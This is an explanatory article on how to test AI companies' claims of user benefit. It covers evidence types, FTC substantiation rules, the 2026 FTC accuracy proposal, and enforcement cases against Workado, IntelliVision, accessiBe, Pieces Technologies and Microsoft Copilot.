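# Testing marketing claims about AI's benefit to users

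## What a claim of user benefit says

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems often claim that their products benefit users, for example that a chatbot helps patients understand their test results or that an office assistant saves workers an hour a day. A claim of user benefit is any such statement made to people who might buy or use the product. Testing one means working out what it means, deciding what observation would count against it, and looking for that observation. Much of the method comes from clinical research, where investigators compare outcomes with and without a treatment, and from psychology, where researchers measure qualities they can't observe directly. Advertising law also matters because it requires companies to have evidence for objective claims before making them.

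An advertisement can make an implied claim, which is one that a reader takes from it beyond what it expressly states. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a health section for its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) offers to help people feel "more informed, prepared, and confident" about their health, and adds that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July, the company began opening the feature to users across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes continuing work on the models so that ChatGPT can "recognize when professional care may be needed". A reader might well conclude that ChatGPT helps people decide when to see a doctor. This would be an implied claim, because OpenAI does not put it in those words.

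"Helps people decide when to see a doctor" could mean any of these things:

- Given a written description of symptoms, the AI model inside ChatGPT can tell an emergency from a cold.
- When someone describes symptoms, the reply contains advice about seeking care that a physician would approve of.
- People who ask ChatGPT see a doctor when they need one, more often than they would have otherwise.
- They make fewer visits that they did not need.
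- They feel surer of their decision, whichever way it goes.
- The advice weighs caution against cost and trouble roughly as the people receiving it would.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would cause many needless visits. A chatbot that reassured everyone might leave its users very confident, including those who needed emergency care.

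### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is that a model can do something, at least under some conditions. An output quality claim is that a product's answers are good by some standard. An outcome claim is that users end up better off. A representation claim is that a system reflects the values of some population, such as the citizens of a country.

OpenAI's two health announcements mix these kinds of claim. Recognizing when someone may need care is a capability. The evidence mostly concerns output quality. Physicians wrote rubrics, which list what a strong response should do, and the company scored its models' responses against them. The personal benefits described are outcomes, but OpenAI mostly speaks of people *feeling* more informed, which they can do even when they are wrong.

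Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the reason by distinguishing a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect measures. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is good evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the stronger the evidence has to be. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers drawn from this work, summarizes the method as asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

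Marketing claims usually depend on several inferences in a row. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two well-supported steps can fail to make a supported chain. In one of the paper's invented examples, a study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Another study finds that lawyers who review a product's drafts catch 99% of its made-up citations. Both figures can be right while a fifth of the finished memos are seriously defective, because the product's search step sometimes misses the controlling case. Neither study looked for missing cases, so multiplying the two percentages would not reveal the problem.

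The chain can break even when the two studies do fit together. Adapted from legal drafts to health advice, Reynolds's formula runs as follows. Let B be a model's test score, D the quality of the reply, and Z whether the person then makes the right decision:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over every possible reply quality d.

For each level of reply quality, the formula multiplies the chance that a model with this score produces it by the chance that people decide well after such a reply from such a model, then adds up the results. One study might supply the link between scores and replies, P(D | B), and another the link between replies and decisions, P(Z | D). But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), and barring luck, P(Z | D) can replace it only if the score carries no further information about people's decisions once the quality of the reply is known. Reynolds gives a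 reason to doubt that in the legal case, where systems with high scores may make their errors more fluently, so that reviewers trust them more. Patients might do the same.

An investigator can also skip the chain and observe users' decisions directly, which Reynolds calls replacement. This supports the outcome claim for the people and the product in the study, but it doesn't show whether the test score meant anything. Representation claims are separate from outcome claims, because a system could mirror a population's opinions closely and still give that population poor medical advice.

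### What the claim leaves open

The standard way for clinical researchers to make a vague question answerable is to specify the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcome, as *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer* sets out. For an AI product, it helps to also specify separately how people use it and over what period.

| Part | Possible readings of "helps people decide when to see a doctor" |
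|---|---|
| System | The free or the paid version; with or without the user's medical records |
| Population | All adults, people with a chronic illness, people who write in a second language |
| Use | A single question about a symptom, or months of conversation |
| Comparator | A web search, a nurse's telephone line, a relative, nothing at all |
| Outcome | Emergencies missed, needless visits, confidence, later health |
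| Period | Tonight, the next year, the time until the next model update |

The system a claim refers to is easy to misidentify because a product and the model inside it often have similar names. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. People use a deployed system, meaning a model version with its instructions, interface, tools and safeguards.

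Researchers often test a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests without going through the consumer product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list reasons the consumer product can behave differently. The company may add hidden instructions to each conversation, route requests to different model variants, or update the model between tests. The product may also search the web or draw on a user's history. Some differences are public, as in ChatGPT's health feature. According to OpenAI, free users get GPT‑5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT‑5.6 Sol, so a test of either model covers only some of the people who read the same announcement. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that research papers state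 which deployed configurations their evidence covers, a practice that would suit advertisements just as well.

The question a trial answers can depend on how it treats people who stop using the product, even when everything else stays the same. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of the same online program for depression. Both recruit the same kind of patient, compare the program with a waiting list and measure symptoms after eight weeks. One trial stops measuring people who quit the program and fills in their scores as if they had continued, while the other follows everybody. The first estimates the program's effect if nobody quit, and the second estimates the effect of a clinic offering it to real patients. A company could honestly report either number as "the benefit",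 but the two might differ greatly for a product that many people abandon.

A claim of benefit has no meaning until someone names the comparator, which is what users would do or have without the product. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a product's utility as a difference, U = C(after) − C(before), where C is a person's capability to reach a goal. The paper allows "before" to mean either what the person could do before ever using the product, which suits a claim about lasting change, or what the person could do unaided at the same moment, which suits a claim about immediate help. The two choices can give results with opposite signs, since someone might judge symptoms well with a chatbot open but, after a year of relying on it, judge them worse alone than before. OpenAI reports in its July announcement that its GPT‑5.6 models outscored GPT‑5.5 on a health test.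 That comparison is useful to somebody choosing between models, but a person with a rash who is choosing between the chatbot and a pharmacist needs a comparison with the pharmacist.

Mondal and Bhardwaj also treat C as a list of indicators. They prefer not to combine the indicators into one number, because that requires deciding how much weight to give each. Someone has to make that decision for every outcome claim. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) raises the question of who should choose the dimensions of human flourishing that evaluators assess. A company, a patient and a health service might each choose a different measure of a good decision about seeing a doctor.

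### When the average improves and a group loses

Most claims of benefit that are backed by numbers rely on an average. In an invented case with 1,000 users, 60% made the right decision about seeing a doctor before the product arrived. With the product, 900 of them improve to 70%, and the other 100, who perhaps describe their symptoms in a second language, fall to 40%. The overall share of right decisions rises from 60% to 67%, so "Users make better decisions" is true on average, even though the group of 100 now makes worse ones. The average also counts every wrong decision equally, whether it leads to an unnecessary appointment or an untreated heart attack.

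Researchers call this variation heterogeneous treatment effects, which *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines as a change in the size or direction of an effect from one subgroup to another. In medicine, even strongly positive trials include some patients who get no benefit and may suffer adverse effects, according to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of clinical trial methods. The review also warns that comparing many subgroups one at a time readily produces false alarms and missed effects. So a company that has looked only at the average does not know whether its product harms a group, and a critic who has searched through thirty groups to find one that did badly may have found a false alarm.

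### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a model without real users. The tasks may be exam questions or written patient cases, and in some newer tests a language model plays the user in a conversation. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and bear most directly on capability and output quality. The main worry about them is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers because something like good judgment about urgent symptoms has no agreed unit. A test of such judgment might mostly reward long or cautious answers. When a company uses a benchmark score as a proxy for user benefit, someone has to show that higher scores go with greater benefit.

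In a controlled user study, people carry out a task under conditions that the investigators set. The most informative version is the randomized trial, which assigns people or groups by chance to use the product or the comparator. People who choose a health chatbot may already differ from those who don't, for example by being younger or more worried. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so a later gap between the groups is reasonable evidence of the product's effect. Investigators report this estimate with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. An improvement of 5 percentage points with an interval from −2 to 12 is compatible with a solid gain and also with slight harm. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, consider well-designed and properly run randomized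 trials the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare interventions. Their reporting checklist includes the comparator, the outcomes and when investigators measured them, the harms, and the size of the effect with its precision, which covers much of what an advertisement tends to omit. Even for a good trial, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as informative about only one specific configuration.

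Satisfaction data include star ratings, surveys, choices between two answers, and testimonials. OpenAI's July announcement quotes an early user who felt "less lost" in his health history. Reports like this are good evidence about how people feel, and sometimes about whether a product is pleasant or easy to use. They are weaker evidence about outcomes, because users have to guess what would have happened without the product.

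Field deployments provide evidence from ordinary use, such as conversation logs, clinic records, and sales or exam results before and after an organization adopts a product. They involve the real system and real users, who may describe their symptoms incompletely or be interrupted mid-conversation. Finding a fair comparison is hard because enthusiastic staff may adopt a tool first, and a hospital that installs one may hire more nurses in the same year. Some organizations address this by introducing a product at randomly chosen sites, which makes the deployment a randomized trial.

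Researchers can examine claims that a model represents people's values by giving it questions from an opinion survey and measuring how closely its answers match those of a human population. This provides quantitative evidence about a claim that a company might otherwise only assert, but construct validity is a problem here too. A model's choice among four survey answers about family or religion may be a poor guide to the advice the deployed system gives when a user asks whether to move an ailing parent into a care home.

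## What advertising law requires behind a claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including misleading advertising. AI products are not exempt, and the FTC has already acted against companies over an AI writing detector (Workado), a chatbot advertised as a robot lawyer (DoNotPay) and several other products. It evaluates claims mostly using two policy statements from the 1980s, one on deception and one on substantiation, the legal term for the evidence advertisers must have.

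The method consists of four questions. What does the advertisement claim, expressly or by implication? Is the claim more than a boast? Would it matter to a buyer? What evidence did the company have before it ran the advertisement? Two invented slogans will serve as examples: "Write your routine emails in half the time," for an email assistant, and "Know when it's an emergency," for a symptom app.

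### From slogan to claim

The Commission considers the overall impression an advertisement would make on a reasonable consumer. The email slogan expressly promises a time saving. A reader probably also assumes that "half the time" includes fixing the drafts, and that the figure holds for ordinary users as well as the company's fastest tester. The symptom slogan is vaguer but arguably implies more: that the app can distinguish emergencies from lesser complaints using whatever an ordinary person types in, and that anyone it tells to wait can safely wait.

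Saying that it never meant to promise all that doesn't help the company much. In its statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) accepts that firms rarely have evidence for implied claims they don't think they are making, but it still expects them to know the reasonable readings of their own advertisements and to have evidence for those. It commits to challenging only reasonable readings. According to Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, the FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, but not that any particular customer was misled.

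Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the Commission may rely on its own reading of an advertisement only when the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it. "Know when it's an emergency" fairly clearly implies that the app can recognize emergencies. A copy test could show whether readers also conclude that they can trust a "wait and see" answer.

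As Sayyed summarizes the law, a disclaimer in fine print does not cure a prominent contrary impression, and a disclosure has to be proportionate to the expectation it must correct. The words "not medical advice" in small gray type would do little to change what people expect from the symptom app. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment is easier to find because it appears in the announcement itself, but a reader could accept it completely and still expect help deciding whether to see a doctor.

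### Boasts, and what matters to buyers

Advertising that makes no claim anyone could check is legally called puffery, which covers obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Sayyed considers much AI marketing puffery, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The Commission generally leaves subjective claims and correctly stated opinions alone because they are neither true nor false.

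A rough test for telling a boast from a claim is whether any observation could count against it. Timing people could disprove that an assistant halves the time they spend on email, but nothing could disprove that it is a "thinking partner". Context can turn a boast into a claim. "Like an expert in your pocket" is vague when it describes a general chatbot, but it starts to look like a comparison with a doctor when it appears under a photograph of one in an advertisement for an app that sorts symptoms. Companies have an incentive to keep slogans vague because it leaves them less to prove, but this only works if readers find the slogans vague too.

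The Commission then considers whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. It presumes that express claims, implied claims the advertiser intended, and claims about central matters such as performance, health or safety are material. It has promised to be especially cautious with other implied claims. Both invented slogans easily meet the materiality test, though a false claim about how many engineers built the app might not.

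Even when a claim is material, the Commission can choose whether to bring a case. Sayyed notes that it looks closely before filing a complaint about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who deceive customers about such products already lose business. The email assistant fits this description well, because someone who still spends twenty minutes on each email will notice and cancel. The symptom app may be just as cheap, but a subscriber could use it for years and learn that its advice was bad only in a real emergency, when it is too late.

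### A reasonable basis, held beforehand

Under the FTC's rule on evidence, a company that makes an objective claim also represents that it has a reasonable basis for it. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis, so a company that advertises without one misleads them about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

If the advertisement indicates how much evidence there is, the company must have that much. If it doesn't, and nothing else shows what consumers expect, the Commission decides what counts as reasonable by weighing six factors. Lawyers often call these the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising. The 1984 statement lists the factors but gives no formula for combining them. The table applies them to the two slogans.

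| Factor | "Write your routine emails in half the time" | "Know when it's an emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A time saving that users can roughly check themselves | A safety claim that users can't check when they need to |
| Product | Writing software | An app people may consult instead of a nurse or doctor |
| Consequences of a false claim | Lost time and a wasted subscription | An untreated heart attack, or a needless trip to the emergency department |
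| Benefits of a truthful claim | Some hours saved | Faster treatment and fewer needless visits |
| Cost of developing evidence | A few days of timing office workers | A large study that follows people after they use the app |
| What experts would consider reasonable | A timed comparison on ordinary emails | Probably a controlled study of users' decisions, with a count of missed emergencies |

Most of the rows give reasons to ask for more evidence from the symptom app's maker, but the benefits of a truthful claim and the cost of evidence are reasons not to ask for too much. If nobody could afford to meet the standard, the maker of a good app couldn't tell people what it does, and some of those people would be worse off as a result.

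But the company might learn very little about emergencies from cheap evidence. Suppose one user in 100 has an emergency and the app misses one emergency in 20. A study of 1,000 users would include about ten emergencies, and the chance that the app catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or roughly 60%. If it did, the company could honestly report a perfect record for an app that would miss about 500 emergencies among a million users. The company could find plenty of emergencies by recruiting people arriving at an emergency department, but those people have already decided that they need care, so they are poor subjects for a study of whether the app helps people decide.

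The email company has a much easier job. It could ask a few dozen office workers to write similar emails with and without the assistant, and time them until they are ready to press send. Because this test would cost so little, the company would have trouble explaining why it hadn't run one.

### Advertisements that cite their own evidence

The six factors set the standard only when the advertisement doesn't state or imply a level of support. According to the FTC, a company that writes "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show" must have at least the level of support it advertises. If an advertisement implies more support than it states, the company needs the amount and type of evidence that the advertisement communicates.

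This matters for AI companies because they often advertise test scores. Suppose the symptom app's maker adds, "Tests prove it catches 95% of emergencies." The company must have those tests. If they gave the model written cases and involved no patients, the sentence might describe the tests accurately and still mislead, because readers may well think the app catches 95% of emergencies among people like themselves. If readers do understand it that way, the company needs evidence about people like them.

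Benchmarks can still count as evidence for narrower claims. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a submission from the three advocacy groups, suggests that benchmarks may work well as support for claims that developers already choose to make. A benchmark is more likely to support "our model identifies emergencies in written cases" than "know when it's an emergency", but companies rarely advertise the narrower claim.

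### Late evidence, and true claims that break the rule

Suppose the symptom app launches in January without any testing, and in June a good trial finds that it works. The company still broke the law in January. The FTC has discretion to consider evidence gathered after a claim in three situations:

- It is deciding whether bringing a case would serve the public interest. If later evidence proves the claim true, a complaint is often inappropriate.
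- It is judging whether the company's original evidence was good enough. Here the new evidence has to shed light on the old. If the company had run a small pilot in December, the June trial might show that the pilot's flaws made no practical difference. Without a pilot, the trial has nothing to shed light on.
- It is deciding whether the company needs an order restricting its future advertising, and how broad that order should be.

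The Commission wrote these rules when products changed slowly. An AI company may replace the model in its app while the same advertisement keeps running, and its evidence is then about the old version. The 1984 statement doesn't address this. The natural reading is that the company needs some reason to think the old results still apply, and a better reason for a symptom app than for an email assistant.

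An unsubstantiated claim is different from a false one, because substantiation depends on the evidence the company had when it made the claim. If the email company never timed anybody, and a university later finds that its assistant does halve the time, the claim was true but unsubstantiated. A claim can also be false despite having a reasonable basis, as when a company runs a careful study, advertises the result, and then learns from a much larger study that the saving was a fluke. The company would struggle to defend running the advertisement after that. When the charge is falsity, evidence counts whether it dates from before or after the claim.

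If the Commission finds that a company lacked substantiation for a claim about an AI product, it has not necessarily shown that the product doesn't work.

### How a health study has to fit the claim

The symptom app would also come under the Commission's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, published in December 2022 to replace a 1998 guide for sellers of dietary supplements. The law firm Cooley (2023) reports that the new version covers health apps and diagnostic tests, among other products, and that the basic legal framework has not materially changed. The guidance mostly adds detail. According to Jones Day's *The FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023), it draws on more than 200 cases since 1998 and includes 23 worked examples. However, Villafranco, Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Misguided*, accuse the Commission of trying to redefine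 the law, and point out that it did not seek public comment first.

The guidance has advertisers match a study to an advertisement by checking whether the participants resemble the ad's audience and used the product in the same dose and manner, whether the study measured the advertised benefit, and whether the effect was large enough to matter.

The symptom app's study might have the wrong population if the company tested university students and advertised to pensioners. The way people use software is comparable to the dose of a drug. If trained nurses typed in the symptoms during the study, the results may not hold for a frightened parent. The outcome would be wrong if the company measured how confident people felt but advertised that they "know".

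The size of the effect is easier to overlook. Suppose a trial gives the app to 10,000 people and leaves another 10,000 to decide as they normally would. In the first group, 61.5% make the right decision about care, compared with 60% in the second. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But that is one additional right decision for every 67 people who use the app, a much smaller benefit than "Know when it's an emergency" implies.

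### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat one implied claim as common to AI marketing in general. It follows a December 2025 executive order that directed the agency to address state laws requiring companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC announced on July 1, 2026, that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish the statement for comment (FTC, 2026).

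The law firm ZwillGen explains the reasoning as follows. AI companies have represented, in words and through the basic appeal of their products, that their systems aim to produce the best output that current technology and resources allow. Consumers rely on this and overwhelmingly accept the answers without checking them. A company that steers its system toward some other aim therefore departs from what users expect and may be deceiving them. The Commission's main concern is ideological steering, such as training a model to correct for what its developer sees as "historical injustices".

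Under the proposal, a company could not defend such steering by pointing to a state law that required it. The Commission suggests that federal law would override such a law, and its main example is Colorado's AI legislation. Companies could avoid liability by prominently disclosing what else their systems prioritize. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, adds that hallucinations, meaning errors caused by the technology's limits, would generally not raise the same concerns.

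The proposed implied claim is mainly about what a system aims to do, much more than how often it succeeds. If a symptom app wrongly sends people home because its model is weak, that would probably not make the claim false, although the app's maker could still be liable for advertising without a reasonable basis. An app that gives good advice might make the claim false by pursuing an aim its maker never disclosed. The proposal would therefore do little to help someone find out whether a product benefits its users.

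One of several objections to the proposal is that the FTC did not follow its own method for identifying implied claims. Sayyed argues that the Commission assumed the implied claim by taking slogans from different companies, many of them puffery, and inferring a single promise for the whole industry. He would require surveys or copy tests for each company's marketing. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF likewise note that the Commission cites no survey, no study of consumer understanding and no complaint data. They add that the companies it quotes promise different things. For example, xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes its Claude models as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

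The Commission cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without fact-checking them. Sayyed points out that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a developer's aims. People could rely on a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The Commission concedes in its proposal that pursuing several objectives at once is often consistent with what consumers reasonably expect.

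Critics also dispute what "accuracy" would mean here. A system that reads medical scans can be right or wrong about a tumor. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a chatbot's individual statements can be accurate too, but that its behavior as a whole can't clearly be called accurate, because many requests have no single correct answer. Developers also have to make value choices to turn a raw language model into something useful. Sayyed gives the example of advice about a marriage. He would confine the theory to things someone could verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

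In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the Commission wrongly equates removing bias with reducing accuracy. If the symptom app misses heart attacks in women because its developers trained it mostly on men's records, correcting that bias makes it more accurate.

Other objections concern free speech. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the Commission's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws but rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech policing". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the plan to an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, they must change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalls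 that the Commission stayed out of a similar question in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

The lack of consumer evidence looks like the most damaging of these objections, because it holds even if the Constitution allows the policy. It is also the easiest to fix, since the Commission could show people the marketing and ask what they expect. The concern behind the proposal is reasonable, and Sayyed agrees that people who use AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers had objectives materially different from those users would expect.

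As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted the statement. Adoption would have limited legal effect, since a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (the law firm BCLP, 2026). The Commission would still have to prove deception in each case, and a court would decide for itself what Section 5 means.

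## AI product claims that regulators and industry bodies have examined

These rules are easiest to understand through individual cases, in which somebody compared an AI company's advertisement with its evidence. Most ended without a ruling on who was right. In a consent order, a company accepts restrictions on its future conduct, and no court decides whether the FTC's allegations were true. The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, which is a much lower standard than proof. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971 to review advertisements, can only make recommendations.

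Enforcers also choose their cases, and they probably prefer claims that are easy to disprove. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025. Nobody knows how many AI advertisements ran that year or how many would have failed an investigation, so the count doesn't show how common false claims are. The cases are more useful as examples of how a company's evidence can fail to match what it advertises.

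### An accuracy figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also claimed to have developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In independent tests on general content, the model's accuracy was about 53%.

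The comparison to a coin toss may be a little unfair. The FTC announcement gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but the formal analysis gives it as the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model classified correctly. A coin toss would flag half of the AI-written texts, but also half of the human-written ones. A detector that flagged 53% of AI-written texts and no human-written ones would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix of the two. That is still far below 98%, so the allegation doesn't depend on which description is correct. But a freelance writer whose client uses the detector would care a great deal about how often it flags human writing, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

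Even a genuine 98% accuracy rate on student essays would not have supported Workado's advertisement, because its customers were checking other kinds of text. Under the order, the company may not advertise how well any AI detection product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. None of the proposed order's nine provisions required a payment, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. The FTC later approved the final order by a vote of 3–0.

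### "Zero" bias and "any" website

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software for home security systems and smart home touch panels. It advertised that the software had zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and that photos and videos could not fool it. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for these claims. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Such variants may help the software cope with bad lighting, but they add no new people, so they can't do much to make it work equally well for everyone.

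A claim of zero bias would be difficult to support even with good testing. Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the software makes ten errors in each group. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.9 percentage points. With error rates of around 1%, one group's true rate could still be twice the other's. The company could truthfully advertise that its test ruled out a gap of more than about one percentage point between men and women. It would need another test before making any claim about skin tone.

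According to the FTC, the Commission approved the final order 5–0. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company must also base any claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake images on competent and reliable testing done before it makes them.

The company accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of technical criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. According to the law firm Hunton, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of the requirements immediately and that an AI process would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that the product did not make all its customers' websites compliant. Hunton lists menus, headings, tables and images among the basic components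 that the company allegedly failed to make compliant.

The claim accessiBe made about "any website" is unusually easy to test, because one noncompliant website refutes it. Compliance is only a proxy for what disabled people need, though. A page could meet a list of technical criteria and still be exhausting for a blind person trying to buy groceries. The FTC didn't need to study whether compliant pages were easy to use, because accessiBe had advertised compliance.

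accessiBe also promoted the product through articles on other websites, which the FTC says it formatted to look like impartial reviews without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. A website owner looking for a second opinion could therefore have found more of the company's own advertising. The company paid $1 million. The final order, as the FTC describes it, bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has the evidence, and from passing off paid reviews as independent ones.

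### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment for medical staff. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a hallucination rate under 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for both "critical" and "severe" cases. The Texas Attorney General investigated and found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

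If reviewers examine n summaries and find no severe hallucinations, the highest rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces' software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so there was enough material, but someone qualified would have had to compare each of the 300,000 with the patient's record.

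The unit used to calculate the rate also matters. At one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54. If the company had counted per sentence, and each summary had 20 sentences, the summaries would contain more than 1,000 at the same advertised rate. A hospital can't tell which count applies unless it knows how the company defined the rate.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose how it defines the metrics in its advertising. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. The agreement involves no payment and lasts five years, though the attorney general can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that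 it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the dispute was settled, no court decided whether the stated rate was accurate.

### Microsoft Copilot and the word "say"

The most detailed public examination of an AI productivity claim is probably in case 7390, which the National Advertising Division (NAD, 2025) closed on May 30, 2025. The NAD opened the case itself, as part of its routine monitoring, to review Microsoft's website claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that businesses buy as an add-on to Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs. It applied the same reasonable-basis factors as the FTC.

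Microsoft argued that its audience was IT and business decision-makers, who go through a sales process of about nine months and can ask questions during it. The NAD replied that the website was open to anyone, and that a later conversation with a salesperson can't correct a misleading claim that attracted the customer.

| Claim | Evidence from Microsoft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot can summarize large amounts of data and draft new content | Product demonstrations | Supported |
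| Implied: it has no important limits on the files it can use | Customer feedback and error logs | Limits exist, but they did not affect how people used it |
| It works "seamlessly across all your data" and "in the flow of work" | Demonstrations and customer feedback | Disclose the limits of Business Chat |
| 67%, 70% and 75% of users say they are more productive | Survey of 885 users | Drop the claim or disclose its basis |
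| Five figures on speed, time saved and financial return | Not reviewed | Microsoft withdrew them |

Copilot could summarize documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to 3,000. Microsoft explained these limits on support pages, but the NAD noted that the claims did not link to those pages. Evidence from actual use persuaded the NAD. Few customers had complained about the limits, and logs from a typical work week showed very few failed or shortened responses. This is a sensible use of deployment data, but error logs would not capture users who learned in the first week that Copilot can't rewrite a long report and stopped asking it to.

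The NAD had more trouble with the word "seamlessly". Microsoft used the name Copilot for the assistant inside each program and also for Business Chat, a separate chatbot that could draw on a company's files but produce only text. Copilot in PowerPoint could make slides, for example, while Business Chat users had to copy and paste its text into them. Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no sign of confusion, but the NAD concluded that buyers would not necessarily understand the difference and recommended that Microsoft disclose it clearly.

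During the inquiry, Microsoft told the NAD that it had removed five claims in the ordinary course of business and would not bring them back:

- People finish everyday tasks 29% faster.
- They write first drafts 43% faster.
- Copilot saves 420 hours a day.
- It saves time on mundane tasks, according to 71% of users.
- Companies can expect a return on investment of between 112% and 457% over three years.

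The NAD did not examine the evidence for the withdrawn claims. It treats them as though it had recommended dropping them, but only to monitor compliance, which is not a finding against them. Copilot may well help people write first drafts 43% faster. Timing people at work could have confirmed the withdrawn claims about task speed, while the main productivity claim left for the NAD to decide rested on people's opinions.

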